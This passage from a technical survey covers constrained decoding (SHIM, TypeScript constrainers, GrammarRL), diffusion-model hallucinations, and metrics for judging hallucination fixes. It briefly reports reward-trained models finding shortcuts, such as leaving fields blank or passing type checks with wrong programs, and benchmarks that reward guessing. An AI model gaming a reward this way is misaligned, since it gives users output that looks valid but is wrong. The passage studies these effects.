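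The researchers drew 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. For every token, they recorded the state of the parser and lexer, the token, and whether the finished output was valid. They then fitted a small statistical model, such as a logistic regression, to predict validity from the parser and lexer state and the token, which took at most five minutes. During generation, the sampler multiplies each allowed token's probability by the predicted probability of a valid output, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The prediction is approximate because two texts can leave the parser in the same state even though the language model would continue them differently.

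The table gives averages over 14 bit-vector grammars with Mistral-7B. The researchers limited ASAp to 100 samples per grammar because of its cost.

| Method | KL divergence from the target | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| ASAp | 0.35 | 16.6 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.04 | 2.5 |

SHIM can be faster than masking, probably because it avoids beginnings that force the model to write long, roundabout outputs. The logistic regression came closer to the target than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars and on three of four database queries. With the full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output, and SHIM took three or four seconds. SHIM will probably work less well on grammars that the model rarely satisfies, because it would have few valid outputs to learn from. For a task like the SQLite scripts, only about four of 1,000 unconstrained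 outputs would be valid.

### When the constrainer rejects valid programs

All these corrections take the constrainer's verdicts as given. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied what happens when the verdicts are wrong. They used a constrainer for TypeScript that checks types as well as grammar, since about 94% of the compilation errors in generated TypeScript are type errors. They tested six models on programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark, with ten runs at each of three temperatures. A program failed if it took more than 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. The table gives the results at the lowest temperature, 0.1:

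| Model | Tests passed, constrained | Tests passed, unconstrained | Over the limit, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.0% | 35.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.5% | 58.4% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 67.6% | 70.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 72.3% | 82.3% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.0% | 74.8% | 6.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 46.5% | 50.3% | 4.4% |

Unconstrained decoding passed more tests with every model and almost never went over the limit. The same was true at higher temperatures, although the difference was not significant for two models at temperature 1. On a second benchmark, MBPP, Qwen passed 79.5% without the constraint and 70.1% with it. The constraint didn't reliably help programs compile either. At the lowest temperature on HumanEval, 98.1% of Qwen's unconstrained programs compiled, compared with 90.9% of the constrained ones, mainly because some of those never finished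 and the constrainer sometimes crashed.

The main cause was that the constrainer didn't support all of TypeScript. It rejected programs that import other code, define their own types, or call a function before defining it. Without the constraint, Gemma-2-2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled. The constrainer would have rejected 982 of them (23%).

One of these programs counts palindromes. It calls a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript permits. With the constraint, the model writes "is", and the constrainer then blocks the rest of the name because the function is not yet defined. The model has to complete the name of an existing function instead, such as `isNaN`, which tests whether something is not a number. The finished program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

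The model's probabilities support this explanation. At temperature 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less probable under the model than the unconstrained ones on 22% of the tasks, and more probable on 2%. For Gemma-2-2B, the difference disappeared on tasks that both methods solved.

### Model, target and constrained languages

Biagiola and colleagues describe the problem using three sets of programs. The model language $L_M$ contains the programs that the model writes with more than negligible probability. The target language $L_T$ contains the programs that the real compiler accepts, and the constrained language $L_C$ those that the constrainer accepts. They define alignment as the share of all these programs that belong to all three sets:

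$$\mathcal A=\frac{|L_M\cap L_C\cap L_T|}{|L_M\cup L_C\cup L_T|}$$

A constrainer is sound if everything it accepts compiles ($L_C\subseteq L_T$) and complete if it accepts everything that compiles ($L_T\subseteq L_C$). For a language with a complex type system, a constrainer that works on unfinished programs can't be both.

How much a constrainer's flaw matters depends on the model. Suppose a model has learned only Java 8. A constrainer that accepts only Java 8 is incomplete if the target is Java 25, and one that accepts Java 25 is unsound if the target is Java 8. Neither flaw does harm, because the model won't use the newer features. The TypeScript constrainer is nearly sound, but it rejects valid programs that the models often write.

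Incompleteness and the distortion from masking make each other worse. No sampler can produce a program that the constrainer rejects, but a better sampler would less often start a program in a way that the constrainer will later block. Using a repaired version of the same TypeScript constrainer, Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 Coder 7B passed 65.4% of the HumanEval tasks without a constraint, 64.2% with masking and 69.2% with backtracking. But backtracking didn't always make up for the constrainer's gaps. On MBPP, two of the four models still did better on their first attempt without a constraint.

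### What a complete constrainer adds

To test a complete constrainer, Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple language for configuration files. They then removed one feature at a time from the grammar. None of the removals stops the model from expressing the required data. The table gives the percentage of files that exactly matched the reference:

| Constraint | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
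|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No dotted keys | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before "=" | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model, Gemma, a great deal but did not help the largest. Without a constraint, about 40% of Gemma's files had errors, while the largest model made errors in only 0.2% of its files, excluding those that timed out. Constrained decoding may therefore help the strongest current models little in languages they handle well.

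When the grammar forbade one optional space, 97% of the largest model's files ran over the limit. The size of a gap in the grammar evidently matters less than how often the model encounters it. Comments and dotted keys are bigger features, but this task seldom required them.

### Training the model to fit the constrainer

If the constrainer can't be completed, developers can train the model to stay within it. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned two models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if a program passed the constrainer's type check and 0 otherwise, with a KL penalty. They trained on the tasks where fewer than 10% of a model's programs had passed this check. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed the tests:

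| Model | HumanEval, constrained | HumanEval, unconstrained | MBPP, constrained | MBPP, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, before | 32.0 | 35.7 | 44.9 | 50.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, after | 32.1 | 32.8 | 46.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, before | 72.3 | 82.3 | 70.1 | 79.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, after | 77.6 | 82.0 | 76.3 | 80.1 |

On HumanEval, the share of unconstrained programs that the constrainer would accept rose from 72% to 92%. This recovered about half of Qwen's loss on that benchmark. For Gemma, the gap on HumanEval closed only because unconstrained decoding got worse, probably because the reward also favoured programs that pass the type check but do the wrong thing. Unconstrained decoding was still at least as good as constrained decoding in every case. The training tasks came from the same two benchmarks as the evaluation, so the improvement could be smaller on new tasks.

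### GrammarRL

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, September 2026) uses a reward that also takes account of meaning. The method trains a model to do well under a grammar without labelled answers. The researchers tested it on translating English into glosses (written labels for signs), sorting research abstracts into a fixed hierarchy of subjects, and extracting the names of people, organisations and places from sentences.

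Masking can go wrong when a model generates glosses. In one example, the model begins with "THE", to which it assigns a probability of 82%. The grammar has no gloss "THE", only longer ones that start with the same letters, so the model has to complete "THEREFORE-DESC" with tokens to which it assigns almost no probability.

For each input $x$, the model being trained generates three masked samples and one more candidate by beam search. The reference model, $q_{\text{ref}}$, then scores each candidate $y$ in two directions:

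$$R_{\text{direct}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\log q_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),\qquad R_{\text{reverse}}=\frac{1}{|x|}\log q_{\text{ref}}(x\mid y)$$

The direct reward measures how probable the output is given the input. It uses the probabilities from before masking, so a candidate that was forced through very unlikely tokens gets a low score. The reverse reward measures how well the model could reconstruct the input from the output, which penalizes candidates that leave information out. The total is

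$$R=(1-\lambda)\frac{R_{\text{direct}}}{\sigma_{\text{direct}}}+\lambda\frac{R_{\text{reverse}}}{\sigma_{\text{reverse}}}$$

where the constants $\sigma$ put the two rewards on the same scale and $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. Training raises the probability of candidates that score better than the average of the others for the same input, again with a KL penalty.

The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama models of three sizes. The score for glosses is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The other two tasks use F1, which penalizes both missed and spurious answers. GrammarRL uses greedy decoding.

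| Task | Model size | Masking, greedy | Masking, beam search | GrammarRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Glosses | 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Glosses | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts | 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Abstracts | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names | 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
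| Names | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

GrammarRL improved on greedy masking in all nine cases, by 9.8 points on average. It also beat beam search on glosses and abstracts, but not on names, where beam search with the original 8-billion-parameter model was 7 points ahead.

The researchers varied $\lambda$ on the smallest model to see what each reward contributes:

| Reward | Glosses | Abstracts | Names |
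|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.2 | 38.4 | 43.5 |
| Direct only ($\lambda=0$) | 45.6 | 28.8 | 59.7 |
| $\lambda=0.25$ | 54.1 | 40.7 | 62.5 |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 57.0 | 39.4 | 57.8 |
| $\lambda=0.75$ | 57.6 | 36.7 | 57.2 |
| Reverse only ($\lambda=1$) | 55.4 | 30.9 | 54.8 |

Training with either reward alone made the model worse at sorting abstracts, and each encouraged a different shortcut. With only the direct reward, the model wrongly left 24% of the name fields blank, up from 9% before training. A blank field always satisfies the grammar and is often quite probable. With only the reverse reward, the share of wrongly blank fields fell to 2%, but the names score also fell, from 75.2 to 59.7 on the 8-billion-parameter model, probably because the model filled fields with wrong names.

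Tuccio and colleagues also compared GrammarRL on the smallest model with sampling methods that used ten particles. On glosses, sequential Monte Carlo scored 23.6, below greedy masking at 33.9 and far below GrammarRL at 55.4. On abstracts, reweighting complete samples scored 44.2 and GrammarRL 40.0. The poor result on glosses is compatible with the gains that Loula and colleagues reported, because sampling methods are limited by the probabilities the model assigns to valid outputs and by the extra checks that guide them. A model with one billion parameters may assign a high probability to a bad translation. GrammarRL changes those probabilities instead of reproducing them, but it needs 5 to 18 hours of training on one high-end GPU and must be retrained for each new grammar.

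### Well-formed and correct

Output can satisfy a constraint and still be wrong. The TypeScript compiler accepts the palindrome program that calls `isNaN`, and the grammar accepts a blank name field. Even a complete grammar for TOML doesn't catch a file that defines the same key twice, an error that accounted for 66 of the 102 faulty files that Qwen-2.5-32B wrote without a constraint. A check for duplicate keys is easy to add, but checking whether a value is true usually isn't easy. If a model prefers "Sydney" to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, a grammar that requires quoted text accepts both, and exact sampling from the target keeps the ratio of their probabilities.

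A strict format can increase the number of falsehoods. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and outputs "I don't know" 90% of the time and a random date otherwise, so it is wrong about 10% of the time. If the format requires a date, constrained decoding rules out "I don't know", and the model is wrong 99.7% of the time. None of the corrected samplers would help, because the distribution they target now contains only dates. To prevent these errors, the format has to allow a value such as "unknown", and the model has to output it when it lacks the answer.

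## Implausible images from diffusion models

Most methods for reducing implausible images change the directions that a diffusion model follows as it turns noise into a picture, since no parser can determine which pixels are allowed in a picture of a hand.

### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise of strength $\sigma$ to real images and have a network guess the originals. Write $D(x;\sigma)$ for its guess from a noisy image $x$. The guess also gives an estimate of the score, the direction in which log probability rises fastest among images with that much noise:

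$$\nabla_x\log p(x;\sigma)\approx\frac{D(x;\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

The simplest sampler then works as follows:

1. Start from pure noise, with a large $\sigma$.
2. Compute the guess $D$.
3. Lower the noise level to $\sigma'$ and move towards the guess, to $D+\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}(x-D)$.
4. Repeat until the noise level is zero. The last step outputs $D$ itself.

Training minimizes squared error, so the ideal guess is an average of all the original images that could have produced the noisy one. This average is often blurry, but that does no harm early in sampling, because the sampler moves only a little way towards each guess before making a new one.

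### Stranded between two peaks

Suppose the data consist of two numbers, −1 and 1, that are equally common. The odds that a noisy value $x$ came from 1 are $e^{2x/\sigma^2}$, which makes the ideal guess $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma=0.1$, this guess switches from −1 to 1 within a few hundredths of zero. Suppose the network has learned a smoother curve, $\tanh(x/0.1)$. The table shows what the last step outputs:

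| Value before the last step | Exact guess | Smoothed guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

At a value of 0.05, the exact score is 95 and the smoothed score is 41. The smoothed score points in the right direction but is too weak, so the sample ends at 0.46, a value the source never produces. Training does little to correct this because, at that noise level, values near zero are about ten standard deviations from both peaks. Training examples almost never land there, so errors there add almost nothing to the training loss. A sampler reaches these values only because of errors it made at higher noise levels.

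Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, named this effect mode interpolation, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. They trained a model on a distribution with narrow peaks at 1, 2 and 3 and drew 100 million samples. Some samples fell between neighbouring peaks. This happened less often when the training set was larger, the peaks were further apart or the sampler took more steps. When they replaced the network with the exact score, no samples fell between the peaks.

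They then trained a model on small images containing at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the images it generated repeated a shape. The blending happened in the network's internal representation, where images with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of normal hands produced some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight fingers.

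The evidence for hands is less direct, because the exact score is unknown. Aithal and colleagues found that the network's predictions fluctuated more during sampling when the final hand was wrong. Discarding images with large fluctuations removed 80% of the wrong hands and kept 81% of the good ones, in a sample of about 130. The filter did much worse in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues, 2025), where discarding 10% of the hands removed only 9% of the wrong ones, about what discarding at random would achieve. Those tests used a fast sampler with 25 steps, which may explain part of the difference.

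### Adding noise during sampling

The sampler described above is deterministic once it has its starting noise. DDIM, a popular fast sampler, works this way. The older DDPM adds fresh noise at every step. When the noise level falls by a small amount $\Delta$, the two updates are, in the notation used here,

$$x+\sigma\Delta\,s(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad x+2\sigma\Delta\,s(x)+\sqrt{2\sigma\Delta}\;z$$

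where $s$ is the score and $z$ is a standard normal random number. Exactly halfway between the two peaks the score is zero, so the deterministic sampler stays put. Going from $\sigma=0.10$ to 0.09, the other sampler adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.045, and the score can then carry the sample away from the middle.

Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, analysed this for mixtures of well-separated peaks. A sample first moves quickly to the line between its two nearest peaks and then along that line. The midpoint repels it, but so weakly at close range that a deterministic sampler may run out of time before it reaches a peak. They tested both samplers with the same trained network on a grid of 25 peaks, drawing 100,000 samples with each:

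| | DDIM | DDPM |
|---|---|---|
| Entered a middle region late in sampling | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Ended between peaks, if it had entered | 73.5% | 10.3% |
| Ended between peaks overall | 7.8% | 0.5% |

The gap remained when DDIM took many more steps, so the fact that it usually takes fewer doesn't explain the gap. Adding a few noisy steps at the end of DDIM also freed some samples from the middle. Ashiq and colleagues present their account as an alternative to the smoothed-score explanation, because their proofs use the exact score. But they also point out that with the exact score both samplers would have an error rate of zero. The two explanations are therefore compatible, with errors in the score bringing samples to the middle and a lack of noise keeping them there.

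With images, noise clearly helps, but its benefit is harder to isolate. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models broke a counting rule that held throughout their training data. For hands, it separately counted images too deformed for anyone to count the fingers.

| Sampler | Shapes, wrong count | Objects on a table, wrong count | Hands, wrong count | Hands, too deformed |
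|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, 25 steps | 3.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 18.1% |
| DDIM, 100 steps | 2.3% | 8.9% | 14.6% | 10.6% |
| DDPM, 1,000 steps | 0.6% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 2.4% |

DDPM was best throughout, but it took at least ten times as many steps. Extra DDIM steps made wrong finger counts more common, perhaps because some hands whose fingers had been too deformed to count became clear but had the wrong number. Fu and colleagues saw similar trends across deterministic samplers in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a much larger text-to-image model. The main drawback of added noise is the extra computing time, and nothing in the theory suggests that it reduces variety.

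### Guidance by a weaker model

Classifier-free guidance, the standard way to improve image quality, combines two guesses. $D_1$ uses the user's label or prompt and $D_0$ ignores it:

$$D_w=wD_1+(1-w)D_0,\qquad w>1$$

The result goes beyond $D_1$ in the direction away from $D_0$. This makes an image of a llama more llama-like and also removes malformed images. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) explains the second effect by noting that guessing without a label is harder, so $D_0$ fits the data more loosely. The difference between the guesses then tends to point back towards real data. In a two-dimensional test, guidance with $w=4$ eliminated the stray samples but also dropped whole branches of the distribution.

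Karras and colleagues avoid the first effect by giving both networks the same label. Their $D_0$ is a smaller, less trained version of the main model, which makes similar but larger mistakes. Contrastive decoding uses a weaker language model in much the same way. In the two-peak example, suppose the weaker model's guess is $\tanh(x/0.2)$. At $x=0.05$, the main model's guess is 0.46 and the weaker model's is 0.24, so with $w=3$ the combined guess is 0.90, close to the peak. At the peaks, the two guesses agree and guidance changes nothing. At $x=0.1$, however, the combined guess is 1.36, which overshoots the peak.

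They measured the results with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method set records of 1.01 for small images and 1.25 for large ones. They also damaged a good model by randomly disabling 5% of its units, which raised its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Guiding it with a copy that had 10% disabled brought the FID back to 2.55. These figures suggest better images without the usual loss of variety, but FID does not measure how many images are invalid.

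Later methods obtain the weaker model differently. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) randomly disables units in the main model, and *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) trains a copy on images generated by the main model.

### Changing the target along the way

Another kind of guidance uses a classifier that can recognise noisy images. Usually the class is fixed from the start, which can force the sampler to make large corrections if the starting noise happens to suit a different class. Triaridis and colleagues choose the class again at every guided step, taking whichever is most probable for the current image:

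$$\hat s(x)=s(x)+\lambda\,\nabla_x\log p(c^*\mid x),\qquad c^*=\arg\max_c p(c\mid x)$$

With two peaks, a sample slightly to the right of the middle gets an extra push to the right. The table shows how far each form of guidance reduced the number of invalid images:

| Training images | Fixed class | Dynamic guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes of only one kind per image | 11% | 74% |
| No shape repeated | −2% | 73% |
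| Hands | 18% | 45% |

For hands, the four classes were the palms and backs of left and right hands. Some errors mixed features of these classes, such as a hand with two thumbs, but the method also corrected other kinds of errors.

On ImageNet, dynamic guidance raised precision (roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones) from 53% to 77%, but lowered recall (the share of real images that resemble generated ones) from 61% to 52%. Some classes also became too common because the classifier recognised them more easily.

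The researchers extended the method to Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older text-to-image model. A language model turned a vague prompt such as "a horse in a field" into specific ones, including a horse lying down. During sampling, a second model switched to the prompt that best fit the partly formed image. Eighteen people judged the results and reported errors in 45.3% of the images, down from 52.7%.

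### Sharpening the score

Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, need neither a classifier nor a second model. They subtract a multiple of the score's second derivative:

$$\hat s(x)=s(x)-\alpha\,s''(x)$$

The second derivative is large where the score bends sharply, mostly between peaks, and close to zero at the peaks. In the two-peak example with $\alpha=0.005$, the smoothed guess at 0.05 rises from 0.46 to 0.83.

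For images, the Laplacian, a sum of second derivatives over all pixels, replaces $s''$. The sampler estimates it by nudging every pixel up or down at random and running the network again. With three random patterns, each applied in both directions, a sharpened step takes seven network evaluations instead of one.

Out of 100,000 samples, the method reduced the number between peaks from 250 to 28 on a line and from 1,627 to 365 on a plane. For images of shapes, it did not raise the share of good images, which stayed at 92%. The share with a repeated shape fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but the share of blank images rose from 1.3% to 5.3%.

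### Training for a steeper score

In June 2026, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, changed the training loss instead. Their starting point is a lower bound on the probability density that a model gives to a point at distance $\delta$ from the data:

$$q(x)\ge C\exp\!\left(-S\delta-\tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right)$$

$C$ is the model's lowest density at the edge of the data, $S$ limits the size of the score, and $L$ limits how fast the score changes from place to place. A smooth score has a small $L$, which forces the model to put some probability outside the data. A larger $L$ lowers the minimum probability outside the data but doesn't guarantee that the actual probability falls, so the argument for the method depends mainly on experiments.

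Computing how fast the score changes at every pixel would take too long. The method uses a network that also predicts a variance $v$ for each pixel of the next, less noisy image, and treats $-1/v$ as an estimate of the score's slope. Training then adds the penalty

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\cdot\frac{1}{\lVert 1/v\rVert^2+\eta}$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength, $\eta$ is a small constant, and $1-\bar\alpha_t$ measures how much noise the image contains. For a single pixel, reducing $v$ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the second factor from about 1/4 to 1/100. The first factor makes the penalty strongest near the end of sampling, when errors tend to appear.

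The table gives the percentage of invalid images before and after adding the penalty. The latent model works on compressed images rather than pixels.

| Training images | Pixel model | Latent model |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 23.3 → 5.2 | 19.7 → 16.5 |
| Shapes | 29.5 → 3.0 | 7.2 → 4.7 |
| Playing cards | 22.4 → 2.3 | 17.6 → 7.6 |
| Chessboards | 71.0 → 56.0 | 11.7 → 9.3 |

The gains were much smaller for the latent model on hands and chessboards. The pixel model's starting rate for hands is uncertain, since another comparison in the paper gives 11.0%.

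There was little sign of lost variety. A larger share of the generated chessboards were both legal and absent from the training data. On ImageNet, the latent model's precision rose from 56% to 68% and its recall from 41% to 51%. Bhosale and colleagues contrast this with a recall of 23% for dynamic guidance, which they attribute to mode collapse. But the two methods started from different models, and the model Triaridis and colleagues used had a recall of only 26% without any guidance, by a similar measure.

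Fu and colleagues tried another change to training, in which the model generates a hand together with its outline. With 25 DDIM steps, wrong finger counts fell from 13.0% to 11.4% and deformed hands from 18.1% to 2.9%. FID worsened from 29.9 to 37.7.

### When blending is wanted

Some samples between two peaks are valid new images, such as a hand with a skin tone between two in the training data. A blend of two finger positions, however, may have six fingers. Dynamic guidance can suppress only the second kind of blend if its classes distinguish finger positions but not skin tones. The Laplacian and the variance penalty don't have this information, so they may suppress both. Chandran and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for designing new proteins, where the uncertain regions are the ones worth exploring.

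A program can easily tell which blends of chessboards are valid by checking whether the position is legal, but no such program exists for photographs. Even the rule that a hand should show five fingers fails when the hand is holding a cup, and ImageNet would need rules for a thousand kinds of subject. In the study with Stable Diffusion, people given the same written guidelines still disagreed about which images contained errors.

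Similarity to real photographs is a poor measure of plausibility. When Fu and colleagues raised the number of DDIM steps from 25 to 100, FID for hands, which measures this similarity, improved from 29.9 to 25.2, but wrong finger counts became more common. A sharp picture of a six-fingered hand resembles real photographs in almost every respect except the number of fingers.

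## What evidence would show that a method works

FID isn't the only measure that can make a method look better than it is. Accuracy can do the same. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first as written and then with an instruction to guess when unsure:

| Model | Instruction to guess | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
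| GPT-5-mini | no | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | no | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the original questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. The first accuracy figures mostly reflected how often each model guessed.

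### Three separate claims

A convincing study has to show that a method produces fewer invalid outputs, that it doesn't achieve this by giving up coverage or right answers, and that it does better than a cheap alternative. Suppose a new training method gives these results on 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| New method | 600 | 100 | 300 |
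| Original model with a confidence cut-off | 600 | 90 | 310 |

The method removes two thirds of the wrong answers, so the first claim holds. It also loses one right answer in seven. Suppressing the original model's least confident answers loses just as many right answers, leaves slightly fewer errors, and requires no training.

A comparison is fair only if the simpler alternative gets as much tuning as the new method. With 500 test questions and a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone typically moves a measured score by about two percentage points. If someone tries 30 equally good settings and reports the best, the score will average about 74%, assuming that the chance errors are independent. An equally good method tested at only one setting would average 70%. Unequal tuning is one reason min-p's reported advantage shrank on reanalysis.

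An evaluation also has to count outputs that never finish. In the study of constrained TypeScript, excluding programs that exceeded the limit would have hidden much of the harm the constraint caused.

### Precision, recall and Mauve

Precision and recall measure validity and coverage separately, without a list of valid outputs. In their simplest form, precision is the probability that the true source could have produced an output of the model, and recall is the reverse:

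$$\text{precision}=\Pr_{x\sim q}(p(x)>0),\qquad \text{recall}=\Pr_{x\sim p}(q(x)>0)$$

Recall is the simplest measure of coverage. Precision equals validity only if the source can produce every valid output and nothing else.

Mauve combines both kinds of error into one number. A language model turns each text into a vector, and an algorithm groups similar vectors into clusters. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the shares of human and generated texts in each cluster. Comparing them directly could give an infinite KL divergence, so Mauve compares each with a mixture of the two, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the points

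$$\left(e^{-c\,D(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,D(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\right)$$

trace a curve, and the score is the area under it. The constant $c$ is normally 5. The first coordinate falls when the model writes text that people rarely write, and the second falls when it misses text that they do write.

The example with outputs A, B and C shows how the three measures differ. The source produces A and B equally often and never produces C. Here, each output is its own cluster.

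| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Precision | Recall | Mauve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5%, 47.5%, 5% | 95% | 100% | 0.97 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.28 |
| 99%, 1%, 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.34 |

A model that produces an invalid output one time in 20 has a nearly perfect Mauve score. Mauve is much more sensitive to lost variety, including in the bottom row. Recall doesn't detect the loss there because it doesn't depend on how often the model produces B, as long as the model sometimes does.

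With real text or images, nobody can check whether $p(x)$ is zero, so researchers estimate precision and recall from samples. A network turns each real example and each generated output into a vector. The usual method draws a ball around each real example, just large enough to reach its nearest real neighbour (or its third or fifth nearest). Precision is the share of generated outputs that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real examples that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated outputs.

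Suppose the network reduces each output to a single number. The real examples are 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, so every ball has a radius of 1, and together they cover the ranges 0–4 and 9–13. A model generates 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8. All five lie in the first range, so precision is 100%. The balls around the generated outputs cover only three of the six real examples (1, 2 and 3), so recall is 50%.

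If the model also produces a nonsensical output at 6.5, precision falls to five in six, or 83%. But the new output's nearest neighbour is 3.7 away, so its ball stretches from 2.8 to 10.2 and includes the real example at 10. Recall therefore rises to 67%, although the model has produced nothing like that example.

*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) measures precision and recall for models such as Llama and Mistral. It reports that fine-tuning on instructions with human feedback raised precision and lowered recall, a trade-off that a single score could hide.

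None of the three measures checks whether a statement is true. Replacing the right birthday in a biography with a wrong one leaves its vector almost the same and normally keeps it in the same cluster, so a model could get every date wrong and still score close to 100% on precision and close to 1 on Mauve. Precision can also penalize a valid output for being unlike anything in the real sample, which makes it a poor test for new molecules or proofs.

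### How many outputs to check

If a model produces invalid outputs at rate $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent draws is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives an upper bound on the rate with 95% confidence:

$$\varepsilon\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model produces no invalid outputs in 3,000 draws, the upper bound on its invalid output rate is about 0.1%. A single invalid output would raise the bound to about 0.16%. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that answers a million questions a day would give 1,000 invalid answers.

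The bound applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. If the testers drew 100 answers to each of 30 prompts, they have 3,000 answers but only 30 prompts. Even if the model handled all 30 perfectly, the same formula with $n=30$ gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of users' prompts it fails on. The bound also assumes that whoever marks the outputs catches every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

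Comparing two methods takes more data than many studies collect. A study needs about 4,700 independent outputs from each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both methods on the same questions can reduce this number if both tend to fail on the same ones.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Whether abstaining is better than guessing depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which most tests don't specify. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. On its ten-point scale, an unhelpful response scores 3 or 4 and a fair response with factual errors scores 5 or 6, so "I don't know" can still score lower than a false answer.

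Kalai and colleagues argue that extra hallucination tests won't change much while the main scoreboards reward guessing. They propose adding the scoring rule to the questions in existing tests, which they call an open rubric. The rule can subtract $L$ points for a wrong answer, or it can give credit $t=L/(1+L)$ for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. Both versions have the same threshold for answering, $t$, and a simple rescaling converts one score into the other:

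$$\text{penalty score}=\frac{\text{credit score}-t}{1-t}$$

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 20% incorrectly, and abstains on the rest. At $t=0.75$, its credit score is $0.6+0.2\times0.75=0.75$. The equivalent penalty for a wrong answer is 3, so its penalty score is $0.6-3\times0.2=0$. The model would have received the same scores by abstaining on every question.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether this scoring would change a developer's decision to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. They used four leading models of the time and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The method, a consistency check, has three steps:

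1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

The check works well on facts a model hasn't learned. Two random guesses at a birthday agree once in 365 times, so the system nearly always abstains. The check can lower accuracy when a model gives a false answer more often than the true one. For the model that names Sydney as Australia's capital 80% of the time and Canberra 19%, two answers agree 68% of the time, and only 5% of the agreed answers are right.

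The table gives each model's results without and with the check. The net score again subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Net score, rule unstated | Accuracy, instruction to guess | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
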